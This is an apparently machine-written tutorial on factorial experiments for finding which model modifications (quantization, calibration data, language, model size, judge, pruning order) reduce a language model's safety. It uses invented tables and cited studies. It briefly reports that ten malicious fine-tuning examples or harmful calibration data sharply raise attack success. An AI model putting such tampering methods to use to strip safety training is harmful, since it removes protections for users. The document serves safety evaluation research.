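# Factorial experiments for finding which model modifications reduce safety

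## Why a drop in safety is hard to trace to one change

A factorial experiment varies two or more things and measures the outcome under every combination of their settings, or a chosen subset of the combinations. Agricultural researchers at Rothamsted in England ran such trials on crops in the nineteenth century, and the statistician Ronald Fisher argued in 1926 that researchers learn more from them, for the same effort, than from trials that change one thing at a time. The design can also help explain why a language model has become less safe. A developer trains a model, tests whether it refuses dangerous requests and publishes the result. Someone else then shrinks the model, retrains it or uses it in another language, and the version people end up with behaves less safely than the published result suggests. Several things have changed by then, and a factorial experiment can show which change,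 or combination of changes, is responsible.

### What happens to a model after its training

A language model is stored mostly as a long list of numbers called weights, and its developer usually keeps each one in 16 bits. Quantization rounds the weights to save space. In a 4-bit copy, each weight takes one of sixteen values, and each small group of neighbouring weights shares a scale. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that rounding to 4 bits shrinks the model to roughly a quarter of its size and reduces its ability only a little. Often a third party does the rounding, with one command. The bit-width is the number of bits per weight after rounding, the quantizer is the rounding method, and a build is the specific set of altered weights that results.

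The simplest quantizers round each weight to the nearest available value. Others first run sample text, called calibration data, through the model, measure how the weights act on that text, and round in the way that changes the output least. Pruning removes weights, typically by setting to zero those that seem to contribute least, and some pruning methods also use calibration data.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, usually to fit a model to a particular job, can undo safety training very quickly. Le's *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* describes a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues raised the harmfulness rate of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 91.8% with only ten malicious training examples. But fine-tuning changes more than one thing, since the model is exposed to new content and also goes through the retraining process, which often includes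 quantization. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) separated these effects by also training the model on data it had generated itself, so that it went through the process without new content. Safety fell only slightly, much less than it did with new data. This suggests that the content was the main cause, which a comparison of only the original model and the ordinary fine-tuned one could not have shown.

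### From prompts to a rate

In a safety test, a model responds to a set of prompts, a judge labels each response, and the labels are counted. One of Kaya's tests used 400 jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's refusals. The model answered each in at most 128 tokens (word fragments). The judge, a second language model, read each request and reply and labeled the reply as complying, partly complying, not complying or incoherent. The result was the share of replies labeled complying or partly complying.

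The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests for which the model's reply provides what was asked. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The two need not add up to 100%, because a reply can be garbled, or the model can agree to a harmful request and then write nothing useful.

The judge can be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, a language model or a person, and every kind makes mistakes. The measured rate of harmful responses therefore depends on the judge as well as the model. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rewording one judge's instructions was enough to move a model's rate from 13.3% to 37.5%.

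### The model people test and the model people use

Developers mostly run safety tests on the full-precision model, which most users never use. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, an August article for Tech Policy Press, Ferrara (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, argued that the compressed version inherits the original's evaluation and that people rarely recheck it. Ferrara holds that an evaluation is valid only for the version on which someone ran it. This also matters legally, because regimes such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly rely on documented evaluations, and a certificate that omits the model's numerical precision may describe a different version from the one people use. There is little reason to expect quantizers to preserve safety by accident, because their makers choose calibration data to preserve capability,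 and that data carries no signal about bias. Ferrara recommends that evaluations name the configuration people deploy.

How much the inheritance matters seems to depend on how far the compression goes. In Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, the research paper behind the article, one test asked models to continue an article that opens on a stereotype. Down to about 4.0 bits per weight, the share of answers that challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype stayed within 5 points of the full-precision figure. At 2.8 bits and below it fell by 25 to 54 points. The paper also shows how poor a record the name of a build can be. Two nominally 3-bit builds stored 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight, because some parts of the model keep a higher precision than the label suggests. (The article had described the labels as understating the compression; the paper's measurements go the other way.)

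Ferrara calls quantization an unusually clean experiment because it doesn't change the training data, objective or prompt. That is fair in a laboratory, where one researcher holds everything else constant. Outside the laboratory, someone running a 4-bit copy on a phone may also be writing in a language the developer hardly tested, and a researcher investigating a drop in safety may be using a different judge from the developer's.

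Published audits have found different effects of 4-bit quantization on refusal. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found that 7 of 11 copies made with two common quantizers lost roughly 12 to 68 points of refusal while text quality held up. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found that for 7 of 9 models, attacks succeeded no more often against the 4-bit copy than against the original. The two audits used different sets of models and different judges, so comparing their averages can't resolve the disagreement.

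### Four cells, and the one that goes missing

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model stays safe when people run a 4-bit copy of it in Swahili. The team deliberately varies two things, bit-width and language, which are called factors. The settings of each factor are called its levels. Bit-width has the levels 16-bit and 4-bit, and language has the levels English and Swahili. A cell is a combination of one level from each factor, so this experiment has four cells. The table gives an invented harmful-compliance rate for each cell.

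| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4% | 4% |
| 4-bit | 4% | 20% |

In English, rounding the weights does nothing. At 16 bits, switching to Swahili does nothing either. Do both and the rate rises fivefold.

The main effect of a factor is the change in the outcome when that factor changes level, averaged over the settings of the other factors. Going from 16 to 4 bits adds 0 points in English and 16 in Swahili, so the main effect of bit-width is 8 points, although users in neither language see an 8-point change. The main effect of language is also 8 points, by the same arithmetic. The interaction is the amount by which one factor's effect depends on the level of the other, which here is 16 minus 0, or 16 points. It is the same whichever factor's effect is used to calculate it.

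Suppose the team changes one thing at a time, which most people would call careful. It begins with the 16-bit model in English and measures 4%. It switches to the 4-bit copy, still in English, and measures 4%. It goes back to the 16-bit model, switches to Swahili, and measures 4% again. The team reports that both changes look harmless. But this method never tests the fourth cell, the 4-bit model in Swahili, which is the one the intended users will use. Running ten thousand prompts in each of the other three cells would estimate the two zero differences more precisely, but would give no information about the 20% in the fourth.

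Another team might make the opposite mistake by comparing the developer's figure for the 16-bit model in English, 4%, with a measurement of the 4-bit copy in Swahili, 20%. Rounding alone could have caused the apparent drop in safety, or Swahili alone, or only the two together. These explanations can't be distinguished from the two figures because the precision and the language changed together, a problem called confounding. If the team also used a new judge for the Swahili responses, the change of judge could account for the difference, and the model may not have become less safe at all.

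The rates are made up, but real experiments have found effects of this shape. In a test that the statistician Christer Hellstrand designed for the bearing manufacturer SKF, a new heat treatment raised the relative life of a bearing from 18 to 21, and a change in the geometry of the outer ring raised it from 18 to 23. Together, the two changes raised it to 106. Engineers had been making such bearings for decades without noticing this combined effect. Ferrara cites work in which quantization damaged fairness most outside English, which hints at similar effects in language models.

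### Adding up losses from separate studies

One shortcut is to measure each change in a separate study and add the losses. Banterhearts, a self-published research programme about running language models on consumer hardware, provides an unusually frank example in its *Technical Report 137* (2026). One of its studies tested models at seven precision levels, from 16 bits down to between 2 and 3. Another varied concurrency, the number of requests that reach the server at once, from one to eight, always with 4-bit builds.

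The synthesis then added the results. For Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, the 4-bit build scored 1.3 points lower on safety than the original, and eight simultaneous requests raised the score by 0.3 points, for a projected loss of about one point. For the larger Llama 3.2 3B, the projected loss was 4.6 plus 0.4, or 5.0 points. Banterhearts used these sums to give 24 deployment configurations a projected safety score and a risk rating. Half of the 24 pair four or eight simultaneous requests with a bit-width other than 4, and neither study had tested any of those combinations. For example, the table projects a loss of 34.9 points for the 2-bit build of Llama 3.2 1B under eight requests, but the concurrency part of that figure comes from a 4-bit build.

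Adding the losses assumes that the interaction is zero. In the invented table, the two separate losses are both 0, so the sum predicts 4% in the fourth cell. That is 16 points too low, and the 16 points are the interaction. The sum can also overstate the joint loss, as it does when two changes break the same refusals. Banterhearts calls its additive model conservative but warns that true losses could exceed the projections, whereas a conservative projection would normally overstate losses.

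The programme's own list of caveats begins with "No factorial design", and its entry on whether effects add up reads "Assumed, not validated". The programme also estimated the size of the missing factorial experiment. Four models, seven precision levels, four levels of concurrency and four serving programs make 448 configurations. At 955 prompts each, that is about 428,000 responses, nearly six times as many as the whole synthesis used.

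Here the assumption probably did little damage. Concurrency alone shifted safety by at most 0.4 points, and Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026) explains why. The server queued simultaneous requests on a single graphics processor, so each one received the same computation as before, only later. That leaves little for bit-width to interact with. The projections are believable because of the queue. A near-zero effect at 4 bits would not have been enough, just as the zero effect for Swahili at 16 bits was not.

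The programme's third study was confounded. Safety fell by about 25 points when Llama 3.2 1B was moved from one serving program to another, but the move also replaced a quantized file in one format with full-precision weights in another, and Banterhearts acknowledges that its data cannot separate the two effects. Kadadekar, in *Edge LLM Inference Under Real-World Constraints*, presents the programme as independent research by one person, who also wrote the audit of 4-bit copies described earlier, so the programme and the audit are not separate sources.

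### Five factors

Five factors serve as the running case from here on. Each poses a question that a research group might plausibly need to answer before it trusts a modified model:

- Bit-width: does a model comply with more harmful requests when its weights take up fewer bits?
- Calibration data: at a given bit-width, does the choice of sample text change how much of the model's safety survives?
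- Language: does a build that refuses a request in English also refuse it in another language?
- Model size: do small models lose more safety than large ones under the same treatment?
- Judge: would another judge, reading the same responses, report the same change?

Changing the judge, unlike changing the other factors, does not affect the model's responses. The judge is on the list because its errors can create an interaction in the data that does not exist in the model, or hide a real one. This can happen if it scores English accurately but Swahili poorly, or if it labels the broken text of a 2-bit build as a refusal.

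## Turning model modifications into factors and levels

A factor's effect has a clear meaning only if its levels differ in one respect. Changing the bit-width, calibration data or model size usually changes several things at once, even though each sounds like a single property. A team therefore has to decide, for each factor, what changes between levels and what stays the same.

### What "4-bit" includes

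llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, has several formats that users call 4-bit. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, compares four of them. Q4_0 cuts the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one scale per block. Q4_1 adds an offset to each block, which helps when the weights don't centre on zero. Q4_K_S and Q4_K_M use blocks of 256 with smaller groups inside them, and average about 4.2 and 4.5 bits per weight. The scales also take up space: in *SHq* (2026), which proposes a new set of rounding values, they add half a bit per weight, so a 4-bit build really uses 4.5.

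Some formats round more than the weights. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model from Cloudflare that answers each question by picking from a fixed list of options. One of their 4-bit builds, Q4_K_M, rounds only the weights. Another, NVFP4, also rounds the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. On the same 2,400 questions, the first build changed 84 answers and the second changed 136, and either figure could be reported as "the effect of 4 bits".

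The program that runs the model, or engine, often changes along with the bit-width, because many quantized files run only in certain engines. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same 16-bit models in six engines, with the same prompts and hardware and with random sampling turned off. One model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, scored between 61.9% and 78.5% on a set of school maths problems, depending on the engine. Its vulnerability to the attacks in JailbreakBench, a safety test, varied by 8.9 points. A team that ran the original model in one engine and the 4-bit copy in another could report a drop in safety of that size even if rounding caused none of it.

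Engines have different default settings for generating text. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) crossed three models, five engines, six benchmarks and four ways of generating text, and attributed about 39% of the variability that users see with default settings to the engine itself. The rest came from random sampling and the differing defaults, which a team can remove by matching the settings.

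A team can separate the effect of quantization from that of the engine by converting the original model to the quantized copy's file format without rounding it, then running both in the same engine. Blagojevich and Sunderland did this with Clef. Moving the 16-bit model from its original engine to llama.cpp changed 16 answers, and rounding it to 8 bits inside llama.cpp changed 25. Comparing the 16-bit model in its original engine with the 8-bit model in llama.cpp would have mixed these two effects, which are similar in size. Converting the original model in this way would also have separated the effect of the serving program from that of precision in Banterhearts' third study.

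A team can hold each other part of the recipe fixed, which limits the result to that setting, or make it a factor, which requires more cells. Kaya, for instance, registered tests of other quantizers and of GGUF, llama.cpp's file format, separately from the main comparison. A team that only wants to know which download to use can also treat a whole recipe, such as "Q4_K_M in llama.cpp", as one level. It then learns which recipe is safer, but can't attribute the difference to the number of bits.

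Writing out the full recipe for each level often shows that more varies between them than the name of the contrast suggests. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) uses the 8-bit mode of the bitsandbytes library for its 8-bit level, which handles unusually large activations separately, with a threshold of 6.0. Its 4-bit level uses NF4, a format with sixteen unevenly spaced values, and 16-bit arithmetic. The two levels therefore differ in rounding method as well as bit-width. To vary bit-width alone, an experiment needs to use the same quantizer, group size and calibration data for both builds.

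### Cells that cannot exist

Suppose a team crosses three bit-widths (16, 8 and 4) with two calibration texts, A and B, to get six cells. The two 16-bit cells are the same model, because the 16-bit weights are not rounded and so no calibration text is used. Quantizers that simply round to the nearest value don't use calibration text either. Statisticians call this nesting, which means that one factor exists only within some levels of another.

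If the team filled both 16-bit cells with the same measurement, they would record the effect of calibration text at 16 bits as zero, as though someone had tested it. That zero would then shrink the average effect.

It is better to run the factorial only among the quantized builds and to measure the unmodified model separately, as a reference. Suppose the reference complies with 4% of harmful requests, and the quantized builds give these invented rates:

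| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 5% | 7% |
| 4-bit | 9% | 19% |

Going from 8 to 4 bits adds 8 points on average, and going from text A to text B adds 6. The interaction is also 8 points, because text B adds 10 points at 4 bits and only 2 at 8 bits. The average quantized build complies with 10% of requests, 6 points more than the reference. That difference is the overall effect of quantization, while the four cells show which quantization choices matter. If the team had copied the reference's 4% into a 16-bit row, the average effect of the calibration text would have been 4 points instead of 6.

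Language and judge are factors that apply to every model, including the unmodified reference. The team should therefore test the reference in every language and score it with every judge. Otherwise, a weakness in Swahili that the model already had would look like damage from quantization. If the experiment includes more than one model size, each size needs its own reference.

### Choosing calibration data

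Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested how much harmful calibration data can damage a model. They took two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, and quantized each to 8 and 4 bits with four quantizers. Quantizers that needed data received one of three sets of ten examples:

- Benign: ordinary conversations.
- Indirectly harmful: harmless-looking instructions with responses that teach the model to obey without question.
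- Directly harmful: harmful instructions with harmful answers.

The outcome was the attack success rate, the share of harmful instructions that the model carried out. The rate was 0.3% for the unmodified Llama model. The table lists the rates for its 4-bit builds.

| Quantizer | Benign | Indirectly harmful | Directly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
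| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

Using 8 bits instead of 4 lowered these rates by at most 7 points, far less than switching from harmful to benign data did. Gemma showed the same pattern, with its rate rising from 9.2% to between 21% and 39% after benign data and to between 53% and 61% after directly harmful data.

These effects are large, but "calibration data" may be the wrong name for their cause, because all three quantizers in the table also fine-tune the model on the ten examples. Qi and colleagues also needed only ten malicious examples to compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety, so the fine-tuning could account for much of the harm here. The comparison doesn't include a 16-bit model fine-tuned on the same examples, so it can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of quantization. GPTQ, a common quantizer, doesn't train the model to imitate its calibration data, so the table is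 poor evidence about GPTQ.

Chen and colleagues also changed the test along with the data. They used a test prompt that demanded obedience for models given indirectly harmful data, which may have raised the rates in that column. The paper's text gives 83.7% where its table has 71.2%, so it is also unclear which kind of harmful data did more damage under LLM-QAT.

Filling impossible cells can distort an estimated effect, as the fourth quantizer, AWQ, shows. Chen and colleagues treated AWQ as needing no dataset, and their table repeats its single figure for the 4-bit Llama model, 42.4%, under all three kinds of data. Among the other three quantizers, moving from benign to directly harmful data raised attack success by an average of 52 percentage points. Including AWQ's repeated figure would shrink that average to 39. The 42.4% also comes from a harsher test that varies the sampling settings.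 Attacks on the unmodified model already succeeded 25.1% of the time in that test, so quantization added about 17 points, not the 42 that a comparison with the 0.3% would suggest.

The quantization method AWQ uses data. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) explains that AWQ looks at activations to decide which weights matter most, and a model has activations only when it processes text. A team should check what a quantizer does before declaring a cell of the factorial design impossible.

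Harmful text can make a model safer. *Q-realign* (2026) describes a method that uses malicious requests to restore a model's refusals while quantizing it. These requests make up 75% of the calibration data by default, and safety worsened when the share was lower. A level called "harmful data" therefore has to specify the requests, any responses attached to them, and how the quantizer uses both.

The right levels depend on whether a team is concerned about accidental damage or tampering. To study accidental damage, it could compare two benign texts that people use in practice, matched for length, number of samples, language and formatting. To study tampering, it could raise the share of harmful examples in steps to see how large a share it takes to reduce safety.

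Adding a level can also show which part of a text matters. In *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026), a calibration set with the correct answers marked raised the accuracy of 2-bit models by 1.93 points over general text. The gain was 1.75 points with wrong answers marked and 1.19 with none marked, so little of the gain came from the answers being correct. Such effects can depend on bit-width, so a team should test its candidate texts at the bit-widths it plans to study.

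### Separating size from family

A small model and a large one usually differ in more than size. If they come from different developers, they probably had different training data and safety training.

Nema, Kadiyala and Krishnamurthy (2026) illustrate the problem in *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models*. They pruned and quantized four models from three developers, then tried to repair the damage with a short round of fine-tuning. They mainly measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text. Fine-tuning cut perplexity by 97% in a pruned 7B model and by 43% in a pruned 2.7B model, and the reductions for two 4B models fell in between. They concluded that recovery "scales with model size".

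But the figure for one of the 4B models, Nemotron-Mini, came from pruning 30% of the weights, while the other three models had lost 50%. The paper also has results for Nemotron-Mini at 50%, measured on different amounts of text. In those results, the repair reduced perplexity from 1,108 to about 42, a cut of roughly 96%, which is almost the same as for the 7B model. For the other 4B model, Qwen3-4B, the cut was 71%. Because two models of the same size differ this much, four models can't establish a trend with size.

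Using several sizes from one family avoids most of this. Clef also comes in a 9B version, and Blagojevich and Sunderland gave both sizes the same treatment. Q4_K_M, one kind of 4-bit rounding, changed 139 answers in the small model and 84 in the large one. NVFP4, another kind, changed 139 in the small model and 136 in the large one, so size made little difference there.

Even within a family, a developer may train the small models differently, for example by having them imitate a larger one. A result from one family also may not hold in another. Testing two sizes from each of two families would at least show whether the effect of size is similar in both.

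### Order as a factor

Someone who both prunes and quantizes a model can do either first, so order can be a factor with two levels. This factor applies only to cells with both modifications.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues studied order in 2024, using 417 combinations of modifications, mostly on Llama-3 8B. They combined compression (pruning or quantization) with editing, which changes particular facts that a model has learned, and with unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge. Each pair of modifications gets two success scores between 0 and 1, one for each order. Call them *s*₁ and *s*₂. The paper defines two measures, which for a single strength of compression come to:

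- Order-free error = 1 − max(*s*₁, *s*₂), the failure that remains even in the better order.
- Order sensitivity = |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, the gap between the orders.

(The printed formula for the first has a minimum in place of the maximum, but the paper's description and its results fit the maximum.)

When facts were edited by fine-tuning and the model was quantized to 4 bits with GPTQ, the edits succeeded 79% of the time in the better order and 43% in the worse (an order-free error of 0.21 and an order sensitivity of 0.36). With AWQ, the success rates were 99% and 95%. Across the quantization experiments, it was generally better to edit first with GPTQ and to compress first with AWQ, so order and quantizer interact.

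The effect of order also depended on the quantization method for unlearning, which is closer to safety. Reversing the order of quantization and the unlearning method RMU changed the model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity by 1 point with AWQ and by 18 points with GPTQ. Order sensitivity also varied by model. For one pairing of an editing method with a pruning method, it was 0.24 on Llama and almost zero on two other models.

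Kolbeinsson and colleagues' "compress first" level can change the number of compressions as well as the order. Most compressed models have to be decompressed before editing, so the researchers compressed them again afterwards. Those models were compressed twice and the edit-first models once. The extra round could account for some of the difference between the two orders.

The order of modifications can also interact with bit-width. In *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) combined quantization with pruning 5% of the weights. At 8 bits, the order made practically no difference to perplexity. At 4 bits, with one of their pruning methods, perplexity was about 50 points higher when they quantized first than when they pruned first. Their general rule is that the stronger change should come last.

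### Models that collapse

The main experiment by Nema and colleagues was a full factorial with three levels of quantization (none, 8-bit and NF4), three of pruning (none, 30% and 50%) and two of repair (with and without). This makes 18 cells for each of the four models, or 72 in all. Quantization always came first, then pruning, then repair.

Seventeen of the 72 models collapsed, which Nema and colleagues defined as a perplexity above 1,000. These 17 included all 16 models that had been pruned after 4-bit quantization. On its own, 4-bit quantization added only one or two points of perplexity, so tests of single changes would not have predicted these collapses.

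The researchers then reran the 16 combinations that include all three steps (two bit-widths, two amounts of pruning and four models) with the steps in three other orders, which added 48 runs. The table shows the average perplexity for each order.

| Order | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Repair, prune, quantize | 19.71 | 20.78 |
| Prune, quantize, repair | 19.73 | 20.67 |
| Repair, quantize, prune | 21.45 | collapsed |
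| Quantize, prune, repair | 20.75 | collapsed |

Nema and colleagues suggest that a 4-bit model has too little information left to work after pruning, but models with just as few bits and just as much pruning worked well when the pruning came first. A software problem might explain the pattern better. NF4 stores each weight as a code from 0 to 15, where 0 stands for the most negative value in a block. If the pruning tool set the stored codes to 0, it would have pushed weights to an extreme instead of removing them. This is a guess, but the pruning results were also odd at other precisions. With half their weights pruned, 8-bit models had perplexities of 22 to 31, while unquantized models had 56 to 1,108. Rounding shouldn't protect a model from pruning, so "50% pruning" may have been a different operation at each precision.

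Nema and colleagues report that order had no significant effect on perplexity among the models that did not collapse (*p* = 0.96). The four orders make 64 cells, counting the 16 from the main experiment. Sixteen of those collapsed, and the test used the remaining 48. At 4 bits, all 16 models that were quantized before pruning collapsed, and none of the 16 that were pruned first did, so the test left out the cells that show how strongly order matters. Nema and colleagues do say that order decides whether a 4-bit pruned model works at all, but a reader who remembers only the *p*-value would wrongly conclude that order makes no difference.

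This problem is called selection on the outcome, and it weakens the comparison among the remaining models too. The orders that quantize before pruning have only 8-bit models left, while the others have both bit-widths. The test also pooled four models whose original perplexities ranged from 11.8 to 26.7, and differences that large could easily hide an effect of a point or two. At 8 bits, where no models collapsed, the two orders that pruned first did better by 1.0 to 1.7 points, though that may be chance. Comparing the orders within each model would be a better test.

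Even a sound result on perplexity would not show whether safety changed. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) found that perplexity did not track safety under 4-bit quantization. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that the effect of order also depended on what was measured, since the pairing with a sensitivity of 0.24 for edits had a sensitivity of zero on a test of general knowledge. Nema and colleagues did not measure refusals or harmful compliance, so their study can't show whether order affects either.

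Keeping the collapsed models in a safety experiment can be as misleading as dropping them. The keyword detector described in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* counts an empty response as a refusal, so a model that produced nothing would get a perfect score. When the calibration data in *Q-realign* was entirely malicious, the model became incoherent and its harmful score dropped sharply. *Q-realign* rightly does not count this drop as a safety improvement.

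Before choosing its levels, the team can run a small pilot with harmless prompts to find where models collapse. In the main experiment, the judge should have a separate label for incoherent replies, and the team should decide what counts as a collapse before it sees any safety results. It can then analyse collapse across all cells, and compare harmful compliance within a part of the grid where every model still works, such as the 8-bit builds in this example. The collapsed cells stay in the results table, marked as collapsed.

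## Estimating effects when every combination is run

A full factorial experiment tests every cell. When each factor has two levels, the effects can be calculated from the results using only addition and subtraction. The four quantized builds in the last invented example cross two bit-widths with two calibration texts. Testing each build in both Swahili and English adds a third factor, which makes a 2×2×2 factorial with eight cells.

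Analysts usually code one level of each factor as −1 and the other as +1. Here W stands for bit-width (8-bit is −1, 4-bit is +1), T for calibration text (A is −1, B is +1) and L for language (English is −1, Swahili is +1). The table shows only the signs of these codes. The English harmful-compliance rates were given earlier, and the Swahili rates are new.

| Cell | W | T | L | WT | WL | TL | WTL | Rate |
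|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, A, English | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 5% |
| 4-bit, A, English | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 9% |
| 8-bit, B, English | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 7% |
| 4-bit, B, English | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 19% |
| 8-bit, A, Swahili | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 8% |
| 4-bit, A, Swahili | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 20% |
| 8-bit, B, Swahili | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 10% |
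| 4-bit, B, Swahili | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 34% |

The WT column is the W column multiplied by the T column, row by row, and the other combined columns work the same way. Each of the seven columns has four plus signs and four minus signs, so it is a contrast that compares one half of the experiment with the other half.

### Seven effects from eight rates

An effect is the sum of the rates, each given the sign in the relevant column, divided by 4. For bit-width, the four 4-bit rates sum to 82 and the four 8-bit rates to 30. The difference is 52, and dividing by 4 gives a main effect of 13 points, the difference between the two averages.

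In English, the interaction between bit-width and calibration text is 8 points, as before. In Swahili, going from 8 to 4 bits adds 12 points with text A and 24 with text B, so the interaction is 12. The interaction across both languages is the average of 8 and 12, which is 10. Halving the signed sum of the WT column, which is 20, gives the same answer faster.

The three-factor interaction is how much that difference changes between languages, which is 12 minus 8, or 4 points. It also equals the signed sum of the last column.

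| Effect | Signed sum | Divide by | Result (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-width | 52 | 4 | 13 |
| Calibration text | 28 | 4 | 7 |
| Language | 32 | 4 | 8 |
| Bit-width × text | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Bit-width × language | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Text × language | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 4 |

In this report, an interaction between two factors always means the full difference of differences, which is 10 points for bit-width and text. Many textbooks divide every signed sum in this design by 4, which halves that interaction to 5 points. A reader who compares interactions from two papers without checking which convention each one uses can be wrong by a factor of two.

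If the unmodified reference model complies with 4% of the harmful requests in English and 6% in Swahili, then 2 of the 8 percentage points in the main effect of language existed before quantization, and quantization accounts for the other 6.

### The same effects from a regression

Fitting a linear regression to the signed columns gives

rate = 14 + 6.5W + 3.5T + 4L + 2.5WT + 2.5WL + 0.5TL + 0.5WTL

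where 14 is the average of the eight rates and each coefficient is a signed sum divided by 8. Setting W, T and L all to +1 returns 34, the rate for the 4-bit build with text B in Swahili. A main effect is twice its coefficient, because moving from −1 to +1 is a change of two units. In an example by Rocke (2025), in *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, a coefficient of −0.5 stands for a fall in the outcome from 1 to 0. With the convention used here, a two-factor interaction is four times its coefficient.

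Statistical software often codes the levels as 0 and 1 instead. With 8-bit, text A and English as the zeros, the same eight rates give

rate = 5 + 4w + 2t + 3l + 8wt + 8wl + 0tl + 4wtl

The coefficient on bit-width is now 4, which is the effect of going to 4 bits in only one setting, English with text A. The main effect is 13. Both numbers are correct, but a team that reports the 4 as "the effect of quantization" is reporting the smallest of the four effects it measured.

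The −1 and +1 coding also makes the columns uncorrelated when every cell has the same number of responses, so dropping one term from the regression leaves the other coefficients unchanged. With 0/1 coding, dropping the interactions would change the coefficient on bit-width from 4 to 13.

Either regression fits the eight rates exactly because it has eight coefficients, so the fit provides no information about noise. Estimating the noise requires the individual responses and repeated builds.

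### What a main effect averages over

The main effect of bit-width is 13 points, the average of four comparisons that range from 4 to 24 points. Going to 4 bits adds 4 points in English with text A, 12 in English with text B, 12 in Swahili with text A and 24 in Swahili with text B.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they test two treatments in one trial. In *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of analysis. An analysis "at the margins" compares everyone who received a treatment with everyone who did not, while one "inside the table" compares individual groups. The analysis at the margins uses the whole sample, but if the treatments interact, it estimates an average over people who did and didn't receive the other treatment, which is usually not the effect researchers want to know.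 Kahan and colleagues ask researchers to state which effect they want to estimate, and to report the interaction with its uncertainty and the results for each group.

The main effect is an average that gives English and Swahili equal weight, because the experiment did. Averaged over the two texts, quantizing to 4 bits adds 8 points in English and 18 in Swahili, so the main effect is 13 points. If nine in ten users write in English, the average effect for users is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 18, or 9 points. A team can make this adjustment afterwards if it has published the eight rates.

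### Why the factorial is more precise

Suppose a team can collect at most *N* responses in total, and each response's outcome has the same variance, σ². The variance of an average of *n* responses is σ²/*n*, and the variance of a difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances.

In the factorial, every main effect compares half the responses with the other half:

variance = σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2) = 4σ²/*N*

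A team that varies one factor at a time needs four cells for three factors: a baseline and one cell for each change. With the responses split equally, each cell gets *N*/4, and each effect compares one changed cell with the baseline:

variance = σ²/(*N*/4) + σ²/(*N*/4) = 8σ²/*N*

With the same total number of responses, the factorial experiment halves the variance of each estimated effect compared with the one-at-a-time experiment. Every factorial response is used in all three comparisons, while a response from the one-at-a-time experiment's Swahili cell can't be used to estimate the effect of bit-width. With *k* factors, the variance is smaller by a factor of (*k* + 1)/2, which is 3 for five factors.

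A careful one-at-a-time team would put more responses into the baseline, since every comparison uses it. The best split brings the variance for three factors down to about 7.5σ²/*N*, which is still nearly twice that of the factorial. Running a separate experiment for each factor, each with its own baseline, is the most wasteful option, and the factorial's advantage is then *k*-fold. This explains the figures in *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST)*, a plan for an HIV-care trial with five factors. It needs 512 participants, against 2,560 for five separate experiments. (That trial runs only some of the combinations, which saves on cells but doesn't change this comparison.)

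The assumption of equal variance is weak for rates. A yes-or-no outcome has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is small when the rate *p* is near zero and largest at 50%. With 1,600 responses and the invented rates above, the factorial estimates the main effect of bit-width with a standard error of 1.67 points, compared with 1.80 for the bit-width effect in the one-at-a-time experiment. The variance falls by about 13% rather than by half, because the one-at-a-time cells all have low rates and the factorial includes noisier cells at 20% and 34%. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) analyses the same complication in medicine, where one treatment's effect changes the outcome rates in the groups used to test the other treatment, and so changes the chance of detecting the other treatment's effect.

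In this example, the factorial improves precision only slightly, and the better reason to use it is that it measures the effects of modifications in combination. The one-at-a-time experiment would find increases of 4, 2 and 3 percentage points from a baseline of 5%. Adding them would predict a rate of 14% for the 4-bit build with text B in Swahili, but the actual rate is 34%.

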